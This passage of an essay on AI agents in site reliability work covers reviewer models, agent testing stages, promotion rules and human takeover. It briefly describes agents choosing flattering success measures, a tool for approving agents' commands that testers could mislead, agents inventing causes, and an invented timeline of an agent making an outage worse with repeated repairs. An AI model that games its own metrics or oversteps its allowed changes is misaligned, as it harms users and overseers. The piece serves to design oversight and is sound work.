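At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of the 100 people, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

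Models bought from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies.

A weaker model can be useful as a second reviewer. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's tests, the leading models were wrong 11% of the time and the small ones 34%. The error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. Given these error rates and correlations, two leading models would both be wrong about 5.3% of the time, compared with about 4.8% for a leading model and a small one. But the small model would also object to many more good actions.

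When several AI models review an action, a majority vote can discard a correct objection. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the others often outvoted it. For a risky action, a team can instead send any single objection to an engineer.

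That policy adds review time. Suppose the team adds a second critic as good as the one in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two critics' misses and also between their false alarms. Together they catch about 35 of the 40 bad actions instead of 32, but they raise about 47 more false alarms, which take nearly five hours to review. The extra review may be worthwhile for drains and deletions but not for restarts.

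None of these studies tested operations agents. A team can estimate the correlation for its own reviewers by giving them the same planted faults and recording which ones each reviewer misses.

### Keeping the author away from the tests

Google requires "independent harnesses", where a harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that the agent that writes code must be strictly isolated from the agent that writes the tests or reviews the code, so that one agent's bias doesn't pass to the other.

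Suppose a specification says that no site may exceed 80% of capacity, and the agent writing the code wrongly counts switched-off machines as capacity. If the same agent writes the tests, it will probably make the same mistake there, and the code will pass. A separate agent that works only from the specification may count correctly. But if both agents run the same model, they may misread the specification in the same way.

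*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the effect of reviewing in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work, with the effect of using a different model. The test material was 30 pieces of code and writing, all generated by one model, with 150 planted errors. Reviewing in a fresh session was only slightly better than reviewing in the original session, and the difference could be due to chance. Two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%.

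The improvement may have come from a more capable reviewer, because the combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. The study is also a single-author preprint, and Song couldn't confirm the origin of some baseline records. Still, it suggests that a separate session alone gives little independence.

OpenAI uses its Codex models both to write code and to review every internal pull request, according to Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews are positive. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's work, adds that developers changed their code after 52.7% of comments.

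These figures show that the comments are useful, but they don't measure how many faults the reviewer misses. OpenAI chose to avoid false alarms even if the reviewer finds fewer faults, because developers stop reading a tool that is often wrong. That choice is sensible for advice on code, but riskier for the last check before an agent deletes a database. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much. OpenAI says testers could sometimes mislead a related tool that approves agents' commands.

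The same separation should apply to measuring whether a repair worked. If the operations agent chooses the measurement, it may pick average response time, which can improve when many requests fail quickly. Engineers should choose the measurement in advance, and software outside the agent should read it.

### Choosing what people review

People still need to review some actions themselves, because otherwise nobody would know what the automated checks miss. Of the 2,000 weekly actions, 40 are bad. An engineer who reviews a random 100 spends ten hours, and the sample contains two bad actions on average. In 13% of weeks, it won't contain any (0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13). If the engineer recognises only 60% of the bad actions, the chance of finding none rises to 30%. A week in which the engineer finds no bad actions is therefore weak evidence that the agents are working well.

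Sampling risky actions more heavily finds more faults. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 actions are drains and configuration changes, and 24 of those are bad. The other 1,800 are routine, and 16 of those are bad. The last column gives the typical error (one standard deviation) when the team uses the sample to estimate the total number of bad actions.

| Sample of 100 actions | Bad actions in the sample, on average | Chance of none | Typical error in the estimate of 40 |
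|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 2.0 | 13% | 27 |
| 50 risky and 50 routine | 6.4 | Less than 0.1% | 25 |
| 80 risky and 20 routine | 9.8 | Less than 0.1% | 38 |

Sampling risky actions more heavily biases the raw results. With 80 risky actions in the sample, about 10% of the reviewed actions are bad, five times the true rate. To correct for this, the team has to count each bad risky action as 2.5 actions (200 ÷ 80) and each bad routine action as 90 (1,800 ÷ 20). The corrected estimate is right on average but varies widely from week to week. In 84% of weeks, the sample contains no bad routine actions and the estimate is about 24 bad actions. One bad routine action in the sample raises the estimate to about 114.

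An even split avoids most of this. It finds three times as many bad actions as a purely random sample and estimates the total slightly more accurately. Google also samples across different groups of incidents to choose which ones experts label by hand, then uses those labels to calibrate software-generated labels.

The choice of which actions count as risky can be wrong. If engineers review only the actions that a critic objects to, they will never learn which bad actions it accepts. They will also miss bad actions in any category they class as routine and never sample. Every kind of action therefore needs some chance of review, including actions that passed every automated check. Engineers can also wait a week before reviewing part of the sample, by which time a leaking program will have triggered its alert again.

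## Testing an agent before giving it more authority

After several weeks of good samples, someone will suggest letting the agent take certain actions without approval. Whether that is safe depends on how the team has tested the agent, under what conditions and how often. Published evidence gives little support for letting agents act alone, so the team will have to collect most of the evidence itself.

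### What researchers have shown

Only two of the 22 systems in Zhao and colleagues' audit could change a running service. To judge the evidence behind each system, Zhao and colleagues grade the strongest test that anyone has reported for it:

| Grade | Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design that nobody has tested | That the idea is coherent |
| E1 | A benchmark with stored data or deliberately created faults | Which system is more accurate on those faults |
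| E2 | Past production incidents, analysed offline | Accuracy on realistic incidents, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | A user study, a silent trial or a real deployment | That people use the system, but not that outcomes improved |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | The effect on recovery and on harm |

A grade applies only to the part of a system that somebody tested. If a company runs its data-collection tool in production but tests its language model's diagnoses on stored incidents, the diagnoses get only an E2.

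Twelve of the 22 systems have some E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. Two of the 22 can make changes: STRATUS, which has benchmark results (E1), and Nissist, which carries out steps from written troubleshooting guides and has a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents (E3). None of the 22 has E4 evidence. There is less evidence for agents with more authority because testing real actions exposes users to the agent's mistakes.

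### How Microsoft tested Narya

Zhao and colleagues found only one E4 result, for Narya, Microsoft's system for protecting virtual machines from failing servers. Narya has no language model, but its tests are a good example for teams that use agents. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes how Narya worked.

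When Narya predicts that a server will fail, it can leave the server alone, stop placing new virtual machines on it, move the existing ones elsewhere, reload its operating system or send it for repair. Microsoft had previously applied one fixed plan to every server predicted to fail, so engineers couldn't tell whether another plan would have interrupted fewer customers.

Narya runs an A/B test, which assigns servers to different actions at random and compares the results. The same server often triggers the same prediction several times, so Narya always gives it the same treatment within an experiment. It counts interruptions from the moment of the decision, because moving virtual machines can take days and a later start would miss interruptions during the wait. It also counts interruptions on the servers that receive the moved machines. It tracks each case for 10 to 30 days.

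In nine experiments, Narya reduced interruptions by an average of 26% compared with the fixed plan. Choosing the best of the tested actions every time would have reduced them by 35%. Both figures cover only the kinds of hardware failure that Narya targets.

In production, Narya tried reloading the operating system on 51 servers with disk errors. It failed on every one because they didn't meet the conditions for a reload. This surprised the engineers, since offline tests had suggested that reloading would help. The action would have been useless across the whole fleet.

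These comparisons took a median of about 30 days to produce a clear result, and one took 140 days. They could do so because Narya handled many similar predictions, chose from a few actions and had an outcome that software could count. An agent that plans its own response to varied incidents seldom has these advantages, which is a reason to test it on one narrow class of action at a time.

Narya's successor began operating in 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that the successor reduced reboots by more than 36%. They don't explain what they compared it with, so this figure is weaker evidence than Narya's 26%.

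### What companies report about their agents

Google's best evidence is the 10% cut in MTTM from AI-written hypotheses, because it comes from an A/B test. But that result supports only the use of the hypotheses, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues publish no comparison between AI Operator and engineers working without it. They also don't say how many incidents the A/B test included, or whether wrong hypotheses made some incidents last longer.

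The whitepaper reports a larger cut, about 44%, for Investigation Dashboards, which gather the graphs and recent changes relevant to an incident and run automated checks that product teams wrote. This figure covers "supported incidents", which may have been easier to resolve anyway, and the whitepaper doesn't describe a control group.

An effect of that size would be easy to test. Suppose two-thirds of incidents last between 11 and 80 minutes. With the significance and power used earlier for canary tests, detecting a 44% cut in duration would take fewer than 50 incidents with the tool and fewer than 50 without it, compared with about 1,400 of each for a 10% cut. Even a fairly small company could therefore run a randomized comparison before accepting such a claim from a supplier.

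Malik reports the most favorable results for agents that act alone. On Microsoft's Azure network, the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of their repairs are unnecessary, and none of those has affected customers.

Malik doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of all incidents that is well understood. A clean record over 50 repairs would be much weaker evidence than one over 50,000. If half of all incidents are well understood, the agents resolve about 45% of the total. Nobody assigned incidents to agents or people at random, so the faster resolution may be partly due to which incidents the agents handle.

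A high success rate on familiar failures can also hide poor diagnosis. Alex Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, describes using Claude for incident response at Anthropic, where he is a reliability engineer. He finds it extremely good at reading logs but prone to confusing correlation with causation. In one case, according to daily.dev's summary of a report in The Register, Claude mistook a broken KV cache for a lack of capacity. A KV cache stores a language model's intermediate results so servers don't have to recalculate them. When it breaks, servers do more work for the same requests, which can look like a shortage of machines. Adding machines might clear the alert, and a test that checked only the alert would then count the wrong diagnosis as a success.

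Anthropic also uses Claude as the first responder when its software tests and builds fail. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the engineer who built this agent describes an evening when about 44 tests weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag that morning. Timing is a useful lead, but it can make a coincidence look like a cause. Turning the flag off and on again in a test system would help show whether it was responsible.

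### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks provide more cases than most companies can publish, but their scores go out of date quickly. In OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark with 335 failures and more than 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements, the best agent solved 11.34% of the cases, but that score is a poor guide to current models.

Zhao and colleagues cite later results from OpenRCA 2.0, which has 500 cases and also scores the steps between cause and symptom. Accuracy was 76.0% for naming the right service, 61.5% when the answer also needed a verified path from cause to symptom, and 20.7% for finding the complete set of causes. In ORCA-bench, which has 1,079 on-call tasks on a live test system, agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases.

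The action determines which of these scores matters. An agent that drains a failing site needs to identify the right site, even if it can't explain the fault, while an agent that writes a permanent repair needs to find every cause. For either action, a benchmark is useful only for rejecting weak agents early, because artificial faults tend to be cleaner than real ones and a model may have learned to recognise the benchmark's patterns.

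### Five stages of testing

A team can test an agent in stages, each exposing users to more risk than the last. Zhao and colleagues propose a similar sequence and add a rule that nobody should claim more for an agent than its highest completed stage supports.

| Stage | What the agent does | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Diagnoses stored incidents and proposes actions | What its actions would have done |
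| Live faults in a test system | Repairs faults that engineers create | How it copes with real traffic and unexpected faults |
| Silent operation | Makes proposals during real incidents, but nobody sees them until afterwards | Whether its proposals would have worked |
| Approved actions | Carries out proposals that an engineer accepts | What would happen without the engineer |
| Autonomy for one class of action | Acts alone under stated conditions | How it would perform on any other class |

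The best class of action to start with is one that is frequent, easy to reverse and easy for software to check, such as rolling back a release that has just raised the error rate. Changing a database's structure is a bad candidate.

In a replay, the agent should see only what was available when the alert fired. If the stored incident includes an engineer's later note that "the 14:00 release caused this", the agent can read the cause instead of diagnosing it. The team should also try a simple rule on the same incidents. If "roll back the latest release" is right in 60% of them and the agent is right in 65%, the agent has added little.

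A test system lets the agent make changes and see their effects. Engineers should include alerts that would clear without action, so they can measure how often the agent makes unnecessary repairs. They should also include faults outside the system, such as a failure at a supplier, where the right response is to call a person. The scoring should penalise an unauthorised change much more heavily than an unnecessary query.

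During silent operation, software records the agent's proposal before the engineer acts and hides it from the engineer to keep their judgement independent. When the engineer and the agent disagree, someone has to work out which action was better, since the engineer can also be wrong.

Once engineers start approving actions, the team should count successful outcomes rather than approvals, because tired reviewers approve too easily. The team can then collect E4 evidence much as Narya did. It assigns half of its services at random to an agent that acts alone on one kind of alert, while engineers continue to approve the same action for the others. For both groups, it measures how long the harm lasts after the alert and counts repeat alerts and new faults over the following week. Afterwards, the team can keep 5% to 10% of cases on the old procedure to check whether the agent's advantage lasts.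 Narya reserves about the same share for trying other actions.

### Finding the right answers

To score an agent on past incidents, a team needs to know which action fixed each one, and records often omit this. In Google's podcast *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Haria says Google might have 1,000 incidents a day and not know what the on-call engineer did to fix 99% of them. The measurements an agent would need may also disappear after 20 or 30 days.

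Google's engineers write detailed reviews of large incidents, but agents usually get authority over minor ones first. The record that engineers confirm when they declare an incident mitigated helps fill this gap. Papapanagiotou and colleagues sort the resulting answers by quality:

- **Bronze:** software has guessed the answer with simple rules, and nobody has checked it.
- **Silver:** software has produced the answer, and comparison with gold answers shows that labels of this kind are reliable enough.
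- **Gold:** a human expert has verified the answer.

Bronze answers can make a good agent look worse than it is. If an agent chooses the right action 95% of the time but 10% of the bronze answers are wrong, it will score about 86% (0.95 × 0.90), or slightly more if some of its wrong answers match wrong bronze answers. If the labelling software and the agent tend to make the same mistakes, the score can be too high.

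A team can measure this error against gold answers. Suppose experts check several hundred of the software's labels and find that 98% of the high-confidence labels are right, and 80% of the others. The team can then use the high-confidence labels as silver answers and keep the rest out of promotion decisions.

Google runs its nightly tests on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether a new release can go ahead. The code that scores mitigations counts only exact matches with the gold answer as correct, and reports two measures:

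precision = correct proposals ÷ all proposals

recall = correct proposals ÷ all incidents that needed an action

Suppose an agent is given 200 incidents that need action, proposes an action in 120 of them and is right in 108. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 54%. Precision matters more when deciding whether to let the agent act alone, because an agent that often calls an engineer is safer than one that guesses. But if a supplier quotes only precision, buyers can't tell how much work the agent will leave to people.

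Under exact matching, an agent scores zero if it would have rolled back the faulty release but the engineer drained a site instead, even though both actions might have worked. Experts can reduce this problem by recording every acceptable action for an incident.

A changing set of incidents keeps the test current but makes scores harder to compare, since a drop may only mean that this week's incidents were harder. A team should also keep a fixed set of past failures and run every new version on it. It should run each incident several times, because an agent may answer differently each time. An agent that is right 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of being right five times in a row.

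When an agent fails a test, engineers often repair something other than the model. Haria describes an agent that had trouble because some of its tools gave times in UTC and others in Mountain View time. Engineers made all the tools use one time zone.

### How many trials are enough

A clean record shows less than people tend to think. If an agent's true rate of harmful actions is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that a clean record can't rule out is the one at which this chance is 5%:

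(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. After 300 trials without harm, the true rate could still be 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000. If there are harmful actions in the record, it needs more:

| Harmful actions in the record | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
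| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

The acceptable rate of harmful actions depends on how much damage a mistake does. In the earlier examples, the limit was 3.3% for restarts and 4.2% for drains during an outage. Showing that an agent meets those limits takes about 90 harmless restarts or 71 harmless drains. For deleting a database, the limit was one harmful deletion in 15,000, so an agent would need about 45,000 harmless deletions. No team will collect that many, so deletions should still require approval, however good the agent seems.

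These numbers hold only if the trials are independent. If an agent restarts 30 copies of a program in one incident, a wrong diagnosis affects all 30. If the correlation within each incident is 0.5, 300 restarts spread over ten such incidents provide about as much evidence as 19 independent trials. The true rate of harm could then be 14%.

Combining different kinds of action is also misleading. An agent may have completed 3,000 actions without harm, but if only 50 of them were drains and the rest were restarts, the rate of harm for drains could still be almost 6%. Unnoticed harm also weakens the record. If engineers discover only half of all harmful actions, 300 trials without known harm rule out only rates of harm above 2%, rather than above 1%.

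A team can also overestimate an agent's safety by restarting the count after every failure. An agent that causes harm in 4.2% of drains will eventually complete 71 harmless ones in a row, after about 480 drains on average. The earlier trials should stay in the count unless engineers have changed the agent in a way that should prevent the failure.

### Why a good record expires

A team that performs ten suitable drains a week needs about seven weeks to collect 71, 30 weeks to collect 300 and almost six years to collect 3,000. The agent or the service will have changed long before the team reaches 3,000.

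A new model can behave differently in incidents that the old one handled well. Changes to the prompt, the tools or the stored troubleshooting guides can have the same effect. In *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*, Theofilos Papapanagiotou of Amazon recommends that teams keep numbered versions of both their prompts and their test sets, which lets them trace each result to a known version of the agent.

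After updating an agent, a team can still rely on part of its earlier record. The team can run the old and new versions on the same 300 past incidents. If they choose the same action in 290, engineers can concentrate on the ten where they differ, then let the new version run for a while without carrying out its decisions. The old version should stay in service until the new one has passed.

Changes in the service are harder to notice. In the summer of 2020, a firmware update caused one of Narya's prediction rules to flag many more servers, including healthy ones. In an experiment on slow disks, leaving the virtual machines in place seemed better at first, but by late March moving them was consistently better. Levy and colleagues never found out why the result changed. One version of Narya therefore gives results less weight as they age, and almost none after three months.

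A team that runs ten drains a week and discards results after three months never has more than about 130 current trials, too few for it to show that the rate of harm is below 2.3%. That limit is low enough for the drain in the cost example, but not for an action that must go wrong less than once in a thousand times. Gateway limits and human approval have to provide the rest of the protection.

Rare incidents are missing from most records. A situation that arises once in 1,000 alerts has a 5% chance of never appearing in 3,000 alerts. Handling it badly will barely change the agent's average score, although that one incident may do more damage than all the others. Engineers can create some rare conditions in a test system, such as two sites failing together. They can also restrict the agent's authority to conditions its record covers. An agent that has only drained one site while the others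 were healthy should ask for approval when a second site is unhealthy.

### Promotion and demotion

Malik's system promotes an agent only after it has met thresholds on five measures throughout a minimum period: successful resolutions, time to resolution, unnecessary or incorrect actions, automatic rollbacks, and how often people override it. The paper doesn't give the thresholds. Google requires "statistically significant success rates" on gold data before an agent can act alone in a defined situation, but it doesn't publish the required rates either.

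Two of Malik's measures can improve even when the agent does not. Reviewers override the agent less often when they stop checking its work, and the success rate rises when the agent attempts only easy incidents. A team should therefore also plant faults to test its reviewers, and report how many suitable incidents the agent attempted as well as how many it resolved.

For draining one of five sites while the others stay below 80% of capacity, the rules could look like this:

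| Promotion | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| From suggesting drains to carrying out approved ones (L1 to L2) | At least 90% precision on recent gold incidents, better results than a simple rule, and successful returns of traffic in a test system |
| From approved drains to acting alone (L2 to L3) | At least 71 harmless drains during separate outages, and recovery at least as fast as with engineers in a random comparison |

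Demotion should be automatic, because an agent can do more damage while people discuss its record. Malik's system lowers an agent's level for one category of incident when failures in that category pass a limit, and can return every agent to giving advice when failures rise overall. A pattern of human overrides leads to a review. Zhao and colleagues add that a change in the available measurements should return an agent to silent operation. Together, these suggest rules such as the following:

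| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One harmful drain | Require approval for drains until engineers have found the reason |
| Three failed repairs among the last 20 | Require approval for that class of action |
| A new model, prompt or tool | Keep the old version in service while the new one repeats the tests |
| Missing or changed measurements | Return to silent operation |
| More failures across several classes | Let all agents only advise |

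The limit of three failures in 20 is a compromise. If 5% of an agent's repairs normally fail, a set of 20 has about an 8% chance of triggering a demotion by bad luck. If the failure rate rises to 30%, the chance is 96%. A limit of two would react faster but would demote a normal agent in about a quarter of such sets.

A mistaken demotion takes up some review time, while a mistaken promotion can cause an outage. Software can therefore demote an agent by itself, but a named engineer should approve each promotion after checking which version of the agent produced the evidence and under what conditions. The team should also trigger a demotion deliberately on a quiet day to confirm that the gateway stops the agent from acting alone and that someone receives its requests.

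## Taking over when the automation fails

Even a well-tested agent will run into an incident it can't resolve. Someone then has to take over a failing service that the agent may have changed several times. The difficulty depends partly on when the agent alerts someone, and engineers disagree about whether it should try to fix a problem before alerting anyone.

### Who should respond first

Boris Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should take every page. Teams set alert thresholds high because each alert may wake an engineer, so they ignore small warnings, such as a 3% rise in the slowest response times. An agent could investigate thousands of these signals and test several explanations at once. It would fix what it could and page a person only for problems it had not seen before, with the evidence already assembled. Engineers would sleep more, and teams would catch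 some faults before users noticed them.

Tane has founded a company, Polylane, on this premise, so he has a financial interest in it. His design also keeps people more involved than his title suggests, because the agent often finishes by writing a fix that an engineer then accepts or rejects. The design therefore avoids paging an engineer at 3 a.m. only if the fix can wait until morning or the agent may apply it without approval.

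Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and agents to resolve many of their incidents. But he doubts that an agent will always stop and call someone when a problem is too hard for it. It may try a repair that makes things worse, then try another. People who join later have to understand the original fault and the effects of every attempted repair, perhaps while the agent is still making changes. He also cites OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents acted in ways their operators hadn't expected.

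The two disagree mainly about whether an agent can tell that a problem is new to it. A new fault can look like an old one, as when Claude mistook a broken cache at Anthropic for a lack of capacity. An agent that makes this mistake has no reason to page anyone. An engineer may still notice the mistake if the agent can only give advice, but an agent that can make repairs risks making what Bilal and colleagues call a "wrong change at the wrong time".

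The published evidence supports Tane on investigation, but little of it covers repair. When software builds fail at Anthropic, the company's agent typically posts a first analysis in about 14 minutes, and its quickest reports identify the cause within four. But its fixes are most often code changes that an engineer reviews and merges, and a failed build delays developers rather than customers. *ActionNex* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that recommends the next action to each person handling an outage and leaves people to carry it out.

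Tane suggests a two-week test in which a team gives an agent read-only access, points it at the noisiest alert, and counts how often engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed. The test takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't resolve Hochstein's concern, because a read-only agent can't make an incident worse. The noisiest alert is also unlikely to produce the rare, complicated incident that worries him. If such an incident occurs once in 100 alerts, a trial with 50 alerts has a 60% chance of containing none.

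To settle the dispute, a company would have to assign incidents at random to an engineer or to an agent that can make repairs, and compare the total harm to users. Comparing average recovery times isn't enough, because some incidents harm more users than others. Suppose the agent saves ten minutes in each of 99 incidents and prolongs the hundredth. Its average recovery time is still shorter unless the hundredth lasts at least an extra 990 minutes. But if that incident harms ten times as many users per minute as each of the others, an extra 99 minutes cancels the gain. Companies could also publish how often harm increased between an agent's first change and its call for help.

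### Bainbridge's ironies

Hochstein's worry has a long history in other industries. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator those they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to handle the hardest cases with less practice, because the easy ones are gone.

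Suppose an SRE team gets two incidents in every 12-hour shift, or 28 a week, and shares them among eight engineers. Each engineer handles three or four a week. If an agent resolves 95% of the incidents, each engineer handles about one every six weeks, and only incidents that the agent couldn't resolve.

Lack of practice affects both action and diagnosis. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and corrected repeatedly. An operator who has only been watching can become inexperienced again. Knowledge is also harder to recall when people seldom use it. In cloud operations, according to *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), an engineer who has seen a type of fault before can often go straight to the likely cause, and gaps in such knowledge are a leading cause of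 slow mitigation.

The operator also lacks context. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from automation has no such period and must act on very little information. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a recent study of supervisors, calls the result the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people may struggle to find the source of a failure and choose a response.

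Automation can also hide a failure until it is severe. If a new release makes each request use slightly more memory every hour, an autoscaler can keep adding copies of the service, and users notice nothing until it reaches its maximum size. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". For an autoscaler, this means alerting an engineer when the number of copies is unusual for the traffic, even if every request is succeeding.

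### How long people need

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured one drawback of letting software act by itself. They had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half, software highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other and left the decision to the student. For the other half, the software changed an aircraft's altitude itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

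Students whose software acted alone took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed than students whose software only highlighted aircraft, though both groups resolved about as many. Students in both groups missed more conflicts when they reported being busier than usual. Tiredness had a similar effect on the highlighting group but no measurable effect on the other. The software failed far more often than a production agent should, so these students had more reason to stay alert than an SRE would.

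Research on cars gives a better idea of how much people vary. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated driving. In one analysis of 520 takeovers, drivers needed 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than the mean, so a deadline based on the mean gives them too little time. Researchers often allow seven seconds, but drivers given that long still show poor awareness of their surroundings. Based on recommendations from several studies, Liang and colleagues estimate that the margin after a takeover should be two to three times as long as the takeover itself. Warning drivers too early can also do harm, because they may treat the request as a false alarm.

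These times end with the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, which isn't the same as regaining control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites other researchers who recommend stopping the car automatically where a driver has almost no chance of regaining stable control. Similarly, an acknowledged page shows that an engineer is awake but not that they understand the incident.

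Seconds at the wheel don't convert into minutes at a terminal, but a team can use the same reasoning to decide how long an agent may work alone:

time for the agent = longest acceptable harm − time to acknowledge − time to understand − time to act

Suppose a company wants to end serious incidents within 30 minutes. In a slow case, an engineer takes 5 minutes to acknowledge the page and 14 to understand the problem, and a rollback takes 6 minutes to work. That leaves 5 minutes for the agent to try to fix the incident before paging an engineer.

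In a severe incident, the agent shouldn't have even that head start. Suppose an agent resolves 80% of incidents within five minutes, and a needless night-time page costs $200 in time and lost sleep. Paging an engineer immediately then costs an average of $160 in needless pages (80% × $200). In an outage that costs $2,000 a minute, waiting five minutes to page costs $2,000 on average, because the engineer starts five minutes late in the 20% of cases the agent doesn't resolve. For a fault that costs $20 a minute, waiting costs only $20 on average. Tane's order therefore suits minor faults. In a major outage, the engineer and the agent should start together, so that the engineer can learn about the incident while the agent works, much as Bainbridge's operators learned about the state of the plant before their shift.

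### When the agent must call a person

AI Operator's calls for help depend partly on the agent recognising that it can't find the cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require circuit breakers that stop runaway loops, but they don't say how many repairs the agent may try. A team can add triggers that software outside the agent enforces:

| Trigger | Example of a rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
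| Time | The alert has been active for five minutes | The agent uses up the time a person would need |
| Failed attempts | One repair hasn't worked | The diagnosis is wrong |
| Spreading harm | The failure rate doubles, or a second service misses its SLO | The fault or the repair is reaching more users |
| Conflicting actions | Someone else changes the same program during the repair | Two repairs undo each other |

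*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) proposes a more flexible system, in which software chooses between acting, gathering evidence, calling a person and doing nothing. How readily it calls someone depends on how busy the engineers are, how important the service is and how much confidence the diagnosis carries. That makes sense for minor faults. But engineers are busiest during large incidents, and a wrong diagnosis can come with high confidence, so neither a heavy workload nor a confident diagnosis should be able to switch off the fixed triggers.

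The invented timeline below shows the difference such limits can make. A new release of a checkout service fails to close its database connections. In one version, the agent pages an engineer only after three failed repairs. In the other, it is limited to one repair attempt and five minutes.

| Time | Three failed repairs before paging | One attempt and five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The alert fires, with 5% of requests failing | The same |
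| 02:03 | The agent restarts the service, and errors dip briefly | The same |
| 02:05 | The agent waits to see whether the alert clears | Software pages an engineer and blocks further changes by the agent |
| 02:10 | The agent plans a second repair | The engineer acknowledges the page |
| 02:11 | The agent doubles the number of copies, which exhausts the database's connections, and 30% of requests fail | The engineer reads the agent's record |
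| 02:19 | The agent drains the worst site, the others overload, and 60% of requests fail | The engineer decides to roll back the release |
| 02:25 | The agent has paged an engineer, who hasn't yet responded | The rollback is complete, and the service recovers |
| 02:29 | The engineer acknowledges the page | – |
| 02:50 | The engineer has reversed the drain and removed the extra copies, and 5% of requests fail | – |
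| 03:00 | A rollback is complete, and the service recovers | – |

The first incident lasts 60 minutes and does as much harm as a complete outage of 22 minutes, about half of the monthly error budget at a 99.9% target. The second lasts 25 minutes and is equivalent to 1.25 minutes of complete outage. Most of the difference comes from the second and third repairs. If the agent had done nothing after the restart and 5% of requests had failed for the full hour, the harm would have equalled three minutes of complete outage, so in this example limiting the number of changes matters more than paging early.

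The limit also causes pages that the team could have avoided. Suppose the agent would succeed on the first attempt in 70 of 100 incidents and on the second or third in another 15. Stopping it after one attempt then causes 15 avoidable pages. If one of the 100 incidents would otherwise go as badly as this one, the limit prevents the equivalent of about 21 minutes of complete outage in exchange for those 15 pages. That is worthwhile for a checkout service, but perhaps not for an internal report that can run an hour late.

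The limit should apply to changes but not to queries. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal -- No Human Required* (2026) describes an agent for a search database that is allowed up to 20 rounds of investigation and repair, and credits this loop with resolving an 18-hour outage. An agent that has used its one repair can still search logs and test explanations while the engineer is getting to a computer.

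### The handover record

The engineer at 02:29 spends much of the next 21 minutes working out what the agent did. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured this kind of work among AI coding agents. They interrupted an agent partway through a programming task and gave its unfinished files to a second agent, sometimes with a record of the earlier work. Compared with the files alone, a full log cut the median number of steps the second agent needed by 57–59%, and short notes cut it by 20–46%. Without a record, the second agent needed the most steps when the first had already responded to a failed test, which is also the position of an engineer who takes over after a failed repair.

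The full log suited software better than it would suit a person. It added about 80,000 characters, nearly an hour's reading at 240 words a minute, while the notes added fewer than 3,000, or about two minutes. An engineer therefore needs a short note with links to the log. At 02:05 in the second version of the timeline, it might contain:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm now | 5% of checkout requests fail at all five sites, and the rate is steady |
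| Reason for the page | The agent has used its one attempt and five minutes |
| Changes by the agent | It restarted all 40 copies at 02:03, and errors dipped for a minute |
| Other recent changes | A new release reached every site at 01:50 |
| Ruled out, with evidence | The network and machines are healthy |
| Still unknown | Why the number of database connections keeps rising |
| Prohibited action | Do not drain site 2 until the storage team confirms that its data copy is complete. Limit its traffic instead |

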